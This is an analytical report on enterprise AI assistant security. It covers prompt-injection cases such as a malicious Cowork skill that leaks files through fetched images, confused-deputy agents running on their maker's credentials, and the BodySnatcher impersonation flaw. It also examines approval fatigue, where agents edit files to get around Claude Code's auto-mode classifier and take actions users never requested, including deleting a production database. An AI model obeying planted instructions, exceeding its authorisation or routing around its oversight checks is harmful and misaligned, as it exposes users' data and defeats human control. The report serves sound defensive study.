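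The exception spares users a tiresome permission request for every seemingly harmless reminder to themselves, but it assumes that a message stays with its recipient. Messages in Outlook and Teams can include images that the program fetches from outside websites when somebody opens the message, so a message to oneself can also pass information to a stranger. In PromptArmor's test, that information included links that let anybody download the user's files.

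The misleading text was in a skill of the kind that users often find online. Five of its 81 lines served the attacker. When the test user asked Cowork for a recap of the week's work, Cowork used the skill and prepared a message that would leak financial and personal data. Cowork's own record of its actions never showed the full text of the message. If Cowork had asked for approval, the user would probably have seen a request to send themselves a weekly recap and had little reason to refuse.

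The attack succeeded in all five trials. That is too few to establish a success rate, since an attack that works 80% of the time would succeed in all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), but it is enough to show that the result wasn't a fluke. PromptArmor first let Microsoft's software choose between two models, then selected the stronger one, Claude Opus 4.7. The stronger model searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents, including every file from that week's earlier Cowork sessions. Newer models may be better at recognising malicious instructions, but those that still miss them may also carry them out more thoroughly.

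PromptArmor published the finding as a risk in the product's design and describes no real victims. It does not report that Microsoft has changed the exception. Microsoft fixed a separate flaw in Cowork's sandbox, which PromptArmor reported on 24 June and Microsoft confirmed as mitigated on 19 August.

Until the design changes, PromptArmor mainly advises reducing what users can open. Administrators can also block downloads from chosen sites or for files with a particular sensitivity label. Staff can then view those files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel, a restriction few finance departments would accept for their spreadsheets.

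### Could an outsider not trick the employee instead?

People also follow instructions from strangers. A convincing email from someone posing as the chief executive can get an employee to send out a salary list, and companies accept that risk whenever they give someone a mailbox. One could conclude that an assistant that can be tricked only adds a new target for an old kind of fraud.

An employee is harder to exploit, though, because the attacker has to persuade someone who may be suspicious, busy or away, and who would need time to find the right files. EchoLeak required only that the email arrive, and SearchLeak required one click on a link that would count as safe under most security training. PromptArmor also warns about scheduled tasks. If Cowork prepares the recap every Friday without anyone watching, one malicious skill can leak a new set of documents each week.

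The comparison also favours the assistant in one respect. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and SearchLeak for all its customers at once, from its own servers, and no company can change its staff's habits that way. But the fixes closed only particular attack routes, and Copilot still reads a stranger's text together with its user's request.

### Agents that run on their builder's access

An insider can benefit from a confused deputy without writing hidden instructions. This can happen when a company gives many employees the same agent and the agent doesn't use the permissions of the person asking.

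Employees without much technical training can build agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. An agent that looks things up in another system needs a credential there. The person building the agent, whom Microsoft calls the "maker", can have it ask each user to sign in to that system or have it use the maker's own credentials for everyone. Microsoft warns in its documentation that using the maker's credentials can lead to oversharing, because a user might retrieve information or carry out actions that only the maker's account allows. Both options are on by default.

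Suppose Priya, who works in human resources, builds an agent to answer questions about holidays and connects it to her department's folder with her own credentials. The folder also contains salary reviews. Her colleague Omar asks the agent how many days off he has left, and it finds the answer. He then asks what his manager earns. Unless Priya has restricted the agent to the holiday documents, it can open the salary reviews too, and the system that holds them will treat the request as hers.

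Omar has not tricked the agent with clever wording. He asked a question, much as Tymshare's user typed a file name, and the check that followed looked at the wrong person's rights. If M is what the maker may do, A is what the agent's tools can do, and U is what the user may do, then the agent can reach M ∩ A, and the user gains

(M ∩ A) \ U

which is everything in the agent's reach that the user couldn't do directly. With end-user credentials the agent's reach is U ∩ A, and the gain is zero.

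Makers have real reasons for choosing their own credentials. In January 2026, Duffy (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum how to build an agent that would give colleagues data from ServiceNow, a platform many companies use for support requests and internal services. Duffy had read access to the data and wanted the agent to use that access instead of the colleagues' own. Duffy called the answer from Microsoft's side wrong, but a coworker then pointed out the setting for maker-provided credentials, which worked.

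This was not necessarily careless. If colleagues need only the status of a request, an agent that returns only the status exposes less than giving each of them a full ServiceNow account would. Using the maker's credentials can therefore support least privilege, as long as the agent's tools are narrow. With broad tools, only the model's interpretation of its instructions keeps Omar from the salary reviews. The maker may also have no right to grant this access. Duffy had permission to read the data, but that is different from permission to share it with everyone who can open the agent.

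Some companies use a shared credential that belongs to no single employee. Goel describes an agent for developers that has company-wide access to source code and internal services, and considers what happens if an intruder takes over one employee's account. Even an account with few rights is valuable to the intruder, who can ask the agent for code that the employee could never open. Goel's remedy is a delegated token for each user.

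Microsoft offers an equivalent remedy in Copilot Studio, where administrators can block maker-provided credentials. Itelio, an IT company that relays Microsoft's announcements, listed the control for general release on 25 August 2026, switched off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, every agent in the affected part of the company immediately requires its users to sign in themselves. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail, because nobody is there to sign in. To keep those agents running, a company has to exempt them or do without the protection.

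Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026), a July roadmap entry, describes a further control that was then still in development. It would detect agents that depend on their maker's credentials and stop makers from sharing those agents, though makers could still use them.

### BodySnatcher

An agent that stays within each user's permissions still has to know who the user is. In January 2026 the security company AppOmni disclosed BodySnatcher, its name for a ServiceNow flaw that let an outsider pose as any employee to the platform's AI agents.

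Companies often connect Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot, to Slack or Teams so that staff can file requests from there. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, traces the flaw to two decisions. The connection used the same secret for every ServiceNow customer, and it accepted an email address as proof of identity, without a password or a second check. An outsider who knew an administrator's email address could therefore chat with Virtual Agent as that administrator and start AI agents with the administrator's rights.

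Aaron Costello, who found the flaw, demonstrated it by creating a new account with administrator permissions. He told TechInformed, a technology news site, that the more agents a company has built for sensitive work, the more an attacker using the flaw can do. AppOmni said the flaw might have exposed data such as social security numbers, health information and financial records, depending on what a company keeps in ServiceNow.

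ServiceNow acted much faster than Microsoft had on EchoLeak. By AppOmni's timeline, it reported the flaw to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025, and a week later ServiceNow had fixed it and emailed its customers. Customers hosted by ServiceNow received the update automatically, while those who run the software themselves had to install it. ServiceNow said it had no evidence of active exploitation, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA's entry in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, also lists no exploitation as of 14 January.

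Conversation logs are somewhat weaker evidence here than usual because, as Costello notes, they would not show that the person who began a conversation was an impostor. Investigators would have to notice something else, such as an unfamiliar network address or a new administrator with an email address outside the company.

AppOmni, which sells protection against such flaws and so benefits from the claim, called BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. "AI-driven" is open to question, because no language model had to misread anything. A shared secret and a missing identity check would have been serious faults even in a chatbot that only filed requests. The agents made them more serious by letting someone using a false name in a chat create accounts. ServiceNow publicly described the flaw more plainly, as one that let an outsider impersonate a user and do what that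 user was entitled to do.

BodySnatcher therefore resembles both a confused deputy and a stolen identity. As with a confused deputy, the attacker had no password and worked entirely through ServiceNow's software. But the software treated the attacker as the employee from the first message, so any rule based on the employee's permissions would have let the attacker through.

### Are the user's permissions enough protection?

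Companies that sell assistants often stress that their products respect existing permissions. Microsoft used almost those words in its notice about Cowork. If that is meant to show that an assistant can't expose anything new, the full argument has to run like this:

1. The system has correctly identified the user.
2. The assistant can open and change only what that user may.
3. The assistant does only what that user wants.
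4. Whatever the assistant retrieves goes only to that user.
5. So nobody gets anything through the assistant that they could not have got without it.

The conclusion does follow if all four premises are true. Respecting permissions guarantees only the second.

| Case | Premises that fail | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, SearchLeak, Copilot Cowork | 3 and 4 | Text from an outsider directs the assistant, and the data can go to the outsider |
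| An agent on its maker's or the company's credentials | 2 | A colleague gets material that only the maker or the company's account may open |
| BodySnatcher | 1 | An outsider counts as the employee |

Copilot did not need to open anything its user couldn't open in any of the three Microsoft cases. Microsoft's assurance was accurate each time, but the user's files were still at risk.

The user's permissions do at least set an upper limit on the loss. An outsider who misleads Dana's copilot can't get the board's papers if Dana can't open them, which is why both The Next Web and PromptArmor recommend tightening access. But this limit protects a company least when the user's job requires access to its most sensitive information. A finance director needs to open the accounts, so they will remain within the copilot's reach however carefully an administrator trims the director's permissions.

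David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista, that would repair the third premise. While a model is processing somebody's text, its privileges drop to those of that person. If T is what the author of the text may do, the assistant's reach becomes

U ∩ A ∩ T

For an email from a stranger, T contains almost nothing inside the company, so the assistant could summarise the email but couldn't search Dana's files while the email was in its history. EchoLeak would have had nothing to collect. But the rule would also stop the assistant from looking up the contract that a customer's email asks about, and for many office workers that kind of help is the reason to have an assistant.

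## Permitted access and forbidden use of confidential data

A user's permissions determine which files and emails Microsoft 365 Copilot can use when it works for that user. For its most sensitive material, a company may want to let an employee read an email but prevent her copilot from summarising it. Microsoft offers settings for this, but early in 2026 customers found that one of them did not work in two email folders.

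### Reading and summarising as separate rights

A sensitivity label can encrypt an item, which limits what each person may do with it. Copilot can summarise a document for a user who has both the right to read it (VIEW) and the right to copy its text (EXTRACT). If the user has only VIEW, Copilot can show them a link, but they have to open the document and read it themselves. Emails marked "Do Not Forward" work this way because their recipients can read the text but not copy it.

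Encryption doesn't keep users' own writing from their copilots. Microsoft notes that whoever encrypts an item keeps all rights over it, so Copilot can always return that content to the same person. A company that wants to keep Copilot away from the confidential emails its employees write needs a control other than encryption.

That control is a data-loss-prevention (DLP) policy, a rule that software applies to sensitive material. An administrator can write one for Copilot that amounts to this:

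```
if the item's label is "Confidential":
    Copilot may show a link to the item
    Copilot may not use the item's content
```

The rule applies whether or not the label encrypts the item. If U is again what the user may do, A what the assistant may do, and F the set of operations that the policy forbids, the copilot's reach should be

(U ∩ A) \ F

Dana may write her own summary of a confidential email, so that operation is in U. The policy also puts it in F, so her copilot may not write the summary for her.

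Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a policy. The writer sent a message labelled "Confidential" about a fictional Project Bunny, then asked Copilot Chat, the chat window of Microsoft 365 Copilot, what it could find about the project. Copilot replied that an internal email existed but that it could not disclose the content.

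The policy has gaps even when it works as designed. According to Microsoft, it doesn't cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025, or the contents of files that users upload into the chat. It also applies only to items that someone has labelled. For example, a "Confidential" label on a team in Microsoft Teams doesn't carry over to the team's messages.

### Why a company would forbid what its staff may do

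A company may have promised a client that no AI system would process the client's documents. It may also worry that summaries make it easy to move information into other documents. Copilot reduces this risk by giving a new document the highest-ranking label among its sources, but Microsoft says this works only in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Blocking an assistant from processing material also prevents outsiders from tricking it into revealing that material.

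The US House of Representatives applied a rule of this kind in March 2024, when it banned staff from using Copilot. Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024) quotes the reason, a threat of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services". Staff were entitled to see the data, but the House objected to where the software would send it. The ban covered the commercial version, and the House promised to evaluate a government version later. In September 2025 it reversed course and planned to offer up to 6,000 licences for a year, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). The version on offer can connect to email and files and comes with "heightened legal and data protections".

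### CW1226324

On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails that their DLP policies should have kept from it. Microsoft tracked the problem as CW1226324 and attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reconstructs much of the timeline from Microsoft's alerts.

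| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the problem. |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues an alert, and starts deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem. |
| 10 February | Microsoft reports that the fix is rolling out. It now dates the problem to 21 January. |
| Mid-February | Press coverage begins. |
| 18 February | Microsoft says it is contacting some of the affected users. |
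| 19 February | Microsoft is still monitoring the fix and expects to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. |

Microsoft's first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", with no mention of a bypassed policy. The Stack suggests that this mild wording is why few people noticed the alert for two weeks. According to TechInformed, the fix had reached most affected environments by 20 February.

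Microsoft did not disclose when the fault began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. The start date matters most. Microsoft (2025) had announced the protection for labelled emails only the previous June, with general release planned for August. If an update broke it in January, the exposure lasted a few weeks. If the fault existed from the start, companies had relied for months on a rule that never covered two of the busiest folders in a mailbox. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked for a post-incident report to settle this, and said that checking Sent Items looks like an easy pre-release test.

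Companies could have investigated some of this themselves by searching Copilot's audit records for labelled emails it had used. The records don't contain the user's request or Copilot's answer, which investigators have to retrieve with a separate search tool. A company would also have had to know about the fault before it thought of looking.

### "Already authorized to see"

The Stack printed Microsoft's full statement, which concerns emails that users had written themselves and kept in the two folders in Outlook's desktop program. Microsoft wrote, "This did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." It added that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but admitted that Copilot should have excluded the emails.

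Read as a defence, the statement amounts to this argument:

1. Copilot Chat gave each summary only to the user whose mailbox held the email.
2. That user was authorised to see everything in the email.
3. Confidential information leaks only if it reaches somebody who was not authorised to see it.
4. So no confidential information leaked.

The first premise depends on Microsoft's statement, though nothing published contradicts it. The second is very plausible, since people may normally read what they have written. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot also read the incoming messages quoted in those emails. This does not undermine the second premise, because the user had received those messages too, but if so, Copilot was processing other people's words as well as the user's.

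If "leak" means disclosure to the wrong person, the third premise is true almost by definition, but the policy exists for a different purpose. Copilot never shows users anything they aren't allowed to open, so a rule against processing labelled emails can only matter for emails the user is allowed to read. Microsoft's description would therefore fit any failure of the rule, even a complete failure in every folder of every customer, so it can't show that a particular failure was minor.

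The phrase "remained intact" is open to a similar objection. The administrators' policies were unchanged, but Copilot didn't follow them in two folders. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, accepts that users saw only what they were permitted to see but still calls the incident a failure of policy enforcement, which seems the fairest description.

Suppose Dana works at a law firm that has promised a client to keep information about the client's planned takeover out of AI systems. She sends an email about the takeover, labelled confidential, and later asks Copilot what she has to do that week. Copilot includes the takeover in its answer. This is a problem only if the use of the data matters as well as who can access it, because Dana already knew about the takeover and no outsider learned of it. In that case, the firm has broken its promise and may owe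 the client an explanation.

Further harm would require another step. Dana could paste the answer into a plan that her whole department can read, or text from an outsider could cause Copilot to send the information out. Microsoft says it doesn't use data retrieved through Microsoft Graph to train the underlying language models. If so, the client's plans would not appear in a later model's answers.

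Copilot's access to the emails was unauthorised only in the sense that the policy had forbidden it to process them. There is no public evidence that anybody read somebody else's mail. Some descriptions of the case overstate what happened. *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, calls it "unauthorized access to private emails" and a violation of privacy rights. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view.

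Microsoft's case is strongest for the Drafts folder, because normally only the author has seen a draft. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros rejects this argument with the remark that "a policy is a policy". Tony Redmond, who is responsible for the guide behind that site, nevertheless told The Stack that the bug was no reason to think badly of labels or DLP policies in general. Harry Mylonas, who works on governance for Amazon's cloud, was harsher, telling The Stack that most executives believe that applying a label fulfils their duty of care, although their security depends on the provider's latest update.

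### Answers with more than one reader

The defence also assumes that the person asking is the only person who reads the answer. Microsoft's own researchers have argued that this assumption is unsafe. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, consider an assistant that helps Alice draft a reply to Bob. If it consults everything Alice may open, the draft can contain information that Bob may not see. They propose that an assistant should use only content that every participant is authorised to access. For n participants with rights U₁ to Uₙ, that is

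U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ

This rule is strict. People often tell colleagues things from documents that the colleagues can't open, and part of Alice's job may be to decide when to. Under the rule, she could still add such a detail to the draft herself, but the assistant could not suggest it. In a large group, the assistant might be able to use little beyond what the whole company can read.

Microsoft has not applied the rule throughout its products. Channel Agent answers questions in a Teams channel, where all members can read the reply. According to Microsoft's documentation, it checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of the other members. It warns the person asking about the risk, and administrators can switch it off, but they can't use a DLP policy to stop it from summarising labelled files.

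### Labels and other companies' assistants

A label restricts only software that checks it. In May 2026, Microsoft asked four office assistants to summarise files stored in SharePoint, its document-sharing system for companies. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* reports that a data loss prevention (DLP) policy blocked Copilot's access to a labelled file, while ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise could read it.

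Microsoft sells one of the four products and chose the test. The policy also blocks processing by Copilot, so it's unsurprising that the other assistants did not follow it. Encryption worked better in the same tests. None of the three competitors fully opened an encrypted file from SharePoint, though Claude could decrypt a preview. But when the user already had a protected file open in Excel, the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins summarised it even though its label restricted copying.

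Microsoft is closing some of the gaps in its own products. itelio relayed a notice that the Copilot policy would cover labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, and that the rollout was due to finish by the end of June 2026. Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reports that another label setting now blocks every feature in those three programs that analyses a file's content. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a Copilot Cowork control for sensitive items that nobody has labelled, which Microsoft expects to release in January 2027.

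When a policy does keep something out of an answer, Copilot tells the user that it left out relevant content, which helps them understand that a summary may be incomplete. Companies can now choose the page that this message links to (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*). The message would not have exposed CW1226324, because Copilot failed to apply the policy and so would not have shown it.

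### Oversharing

In CW1226324, the users were allowed to read the emails. In other cases, files are open to far more staff than intended, which administrators call oversharing. The law firm Troutman (2025) writes that many organisations rely on "security by obscurity", meaning that sensitive files are safe because staff don't know where to look.

Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* lists common causes of oversharing. Somebody shares a site with the group "Everyone except external users", or a folder in a restricted library ends up open to more people than the library itself. Such mistakes can go unnoticed for years, until an employee asks Copilot what the company pays its managers and Copilot finds a salary file the employee could already open.

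Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* quotes a report that some Microsoft customers had opened their personnel software to all staff because that was easier than selecting individual users. After they introduced Copilot, they discovered that employees could use it to read personnel documents and an executive's emails. The report does not name the companies.

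The best recent measurement comes from Concentric AI, which sells data security software. Petri reports that the company found in 2025 that 16% of business-critical data in the average organisation using Microsoft 365 was overshared, meaning that too many people could open it. Concentric AI has an interest in a high figure, and the result depends on a judgement about how many people is too many.

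Concentric AI's more dramatic figure is weaker evidence of oversharing. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* reports that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025. The data came from Concentric AI's own customers, who may not be typical. The figure also counts every kind of access, so it would include a finance director's copilot reading the accounts each morning, which involves no oversharing.

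Petri's title attributes the problem to permissions, and Copilot indeed doesn't create them. Before Copilot, an employee who typed the right words into company-wide search could already find an overshared file. Copilot makes this more likely because it can search on its own while answering a question about something else, so an employee can come across a colleague's salary without looking for it.

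Microsoft lets administrators hide a SharePoint site from both Copilot and company-wide search with a setting called Restricted Content Discovery. Microsoft notes that the setting doesn't change permissions, so anyone with access can still visit the site and open its files. It makes the files hard to find again, as they were before Copilot, which may be useful while a company corrects its permissions. In Microsoft's May tests, Copilot could still find a file on a hidden site if the user had recently worked with it.

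## Approval prompts and whether they amount to oversight

A valid token doesn't show that anybody wanted the request it came with, and a DLP policy covers only what an administrator thought to forbid. Many assistants therefore ask the user. Before the harness runs a command or changes a file, it displays an approval prompt, a dialog in which the user can allow or refuse the tool call. In a terminal it might look like this:

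```
The assistant wants to run:
    bash scripts/reset-db.sh --target db-4471
  1. Yes
  2. Yes, and don't ask again for bash commands
  3. No
```

Answering "Yes" to an approval prompt amounts to oversight only if the prompt gives the user an accurate and sufficient idea of what will happen, and the user actually judges the request. The answer also has to come before the action, when a refusal can still prevent it.

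The prompt above shows the exact command, but a user can judge that command only by opening the script and finding out what db-4471 is. The request that deleted PocketOS's production database had the same weakness, because it identified the volume only by an ID. Even someone who carefully read an approval prompt for that request could have mistaken the volume for a staging one.

Let s be the share of harmful actions for which the assistant asks first, i the share of those prompts that would reveal the harm to a careful reader, and r the share of revealing prompts that the user refuses. The prompts then prevent

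s × i × r

of the harmful actions. At 80% each, they prevent about half. If any of the three is zero, they prevent nothing, however good the other two are.

### How often people approve without reading

People who see many similar requests tend to stop examining them, which security specialists call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

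A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that users review requests carelessly. If 97 out of 100 requests are for harmless work such as running tests, a perfect reviewer approves 97. Anthropic grants that most requests are probably routine, but says that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely. But users can also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

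Users' settings are better evidence, because users can't review prompts they have switched off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Broad rules that allow commands in advance, which UpGuard found in public configuration files, were also common among active users generally. Some of the sessions without prompts may have run on disposable machines, where skipping prompts is reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't report how many did.

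*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. The survey followed interviews with 18 practitioners, one of whom complained of having to click something every 10 seconds.

But 76.6% also said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. This is the best defence of approval prompts. A developer who clicks through fifty test runs but checks and rejects the one deletion is using their attention well, even though their approval rate is 98%.

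Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on that defence in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected services, at 36%. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

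Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear more and approve more, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show what causes it. Developers who inspected diffs, which give the reader a concrete line-by-line list of changes to check, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close review.

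Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so neither can establish how common careless approval is. Records of what people did show a similar decline in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests that AI agents submitted. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Better agents could explain some of this, but the rise in approvals tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, and approval of human developers' pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period.

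Experienced users may replace approving each action with watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This kind of oversight can catch an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it would hardly have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

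### Auto mode

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic lets a language model answer most of the prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model acts as a classifier, deciding which actions may run and which to block. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it became the default on every plan with version 2.1.283.

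As Anthropic describes it, the procedure is roughly this:

```
if the tool only reads or searches, or a narrow rule allows it:
    run it
else if it edits a file inside the project folder:
    run it
else if the classifier judges it unsafe or unauthorised:
    block it and give the agent the reason
else:
    run it
```

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could sway it with a persuasive justification, or tool output, which could contain instructions planted by an outsider. This also leaves out some relevant facts. For example, if the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that number in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

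Claude Code's classifier first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions that check flags. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Auto mode also sets aside the user's broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python script, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier. It can therefore be stricter than manual approval for a user with many such rules.

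### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then checked what auto mode would have done with the same commands.

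Anthropic reports that people stopped 143 commands and auto mode stopped 937. Auto mode alone stopped 800 and people alone stopped 6, so both stopped the same 137.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode's classifier caught 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is barely more than the classifier alone, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed (about 5%). The missed commands may have looked less dangerous than the others.

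Testers also did worse in long sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. If the vendor didn't, the people who got through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start.

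The experiment has other limits. Anthropic sells the product and published the result while announcing the new default. The testers were using somebody else's environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and some may have assumed that the organisers had planned whatever appeared on the screen. Developers have more reason to be careful with their own company's systems. But even if they were three times as attentive as the testers, they would catch only about 41% of such commands.

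Suppose every prompt is clear (i = 1), people refuse as often as the testers did (r = 0.136), and harmful actions are spread evenly over all sessions, a quarter of which have no prompts (s = 0.75). As a rough estimate, the formula then implies that prompts would stop 0.75 × 1 × 0.136, or about 10%, of harmful actions.

People can do much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions.

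Differences between the two studies could explain much of the gap. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Yan's participants spent little more than two minutes on their decisions, so they had less time to tire. More than a third of the requests they saw deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, and people are generally worse at spotting things they rarely see.

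Approving an action beyond the original request is also not always a lapse. In Yan's study, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task didn't require it. Only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some of the 30 may have used the approval prompt as intended, by reading the request and deciding that the call was a good idea.

Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more selective. Another group in the study could set standing rules at the start of the day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up in those prompts, and overall the group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions.

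### Real sessions and simulated attacks

Anthropic also studied real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model then rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

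These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would be harmful, so manual approval would do slightly better. The real numbers may instead favour auto mode even more strongly than the published shares do, but nobody outside the company can tell.

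Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review changes to important production systems themselves, so manual sessions may include more work that could cause serious damage. That would make manual approval look worse than it is.

In a test Anthropic commissioned, the outside evaluator Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks bypassed, so the models' own resistance seems to explain most of that result. In another commissioned test, which used synthetic attacks, Apollo Research found that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

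Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He also wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that another researcher published a working attack on auto mode on 26 August, which succeeded in 60–80% of a small number of attempts.

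### When the user's wishes are ambiguous

The testers used commands that were dangerous whoever asked for them, but many harmful actions are ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on these. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for everyday maintenance, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old branches (separate lines of work on a project's code). Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves the target, the extent or the level of risk partly unspecified. A list hidden from the agent sets out what the user has authorised and what the agent must leave alone.

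The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, made 253 changes during the test.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all unauthorised changes that went through | 81.0% |
| Share of the unauthorised changes checked by the classifier that went through | 70.3% |
| Share of the authorised changes checked by the classifier that it blocked | 31.9% |

Among the 160 changes it checked, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones. On these tasks, a block was almost no indication of whether the user had authorised the change. The comparison is slightly unfair to the classifier, because agents sometimes retried commands it had wrongly blocked, and each retry counted as another mistake.

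The other 93 changes never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing files inside the project folder. Anthropic lets such edits through on the grounds that developers can review and reverse them later. In the benchmark, some of these files recorded the state of the systems, so editing a file had the same effect as running a command. Ji and colleagues found that agents edited files in this way when the usual command was unavailable, without trying to evade the check.

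The classifier was also more likely to flag deleting many branches than deleting a single branch that belonged to someone else. It seems to have responded more to the scale of an action than to who owned the branches. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

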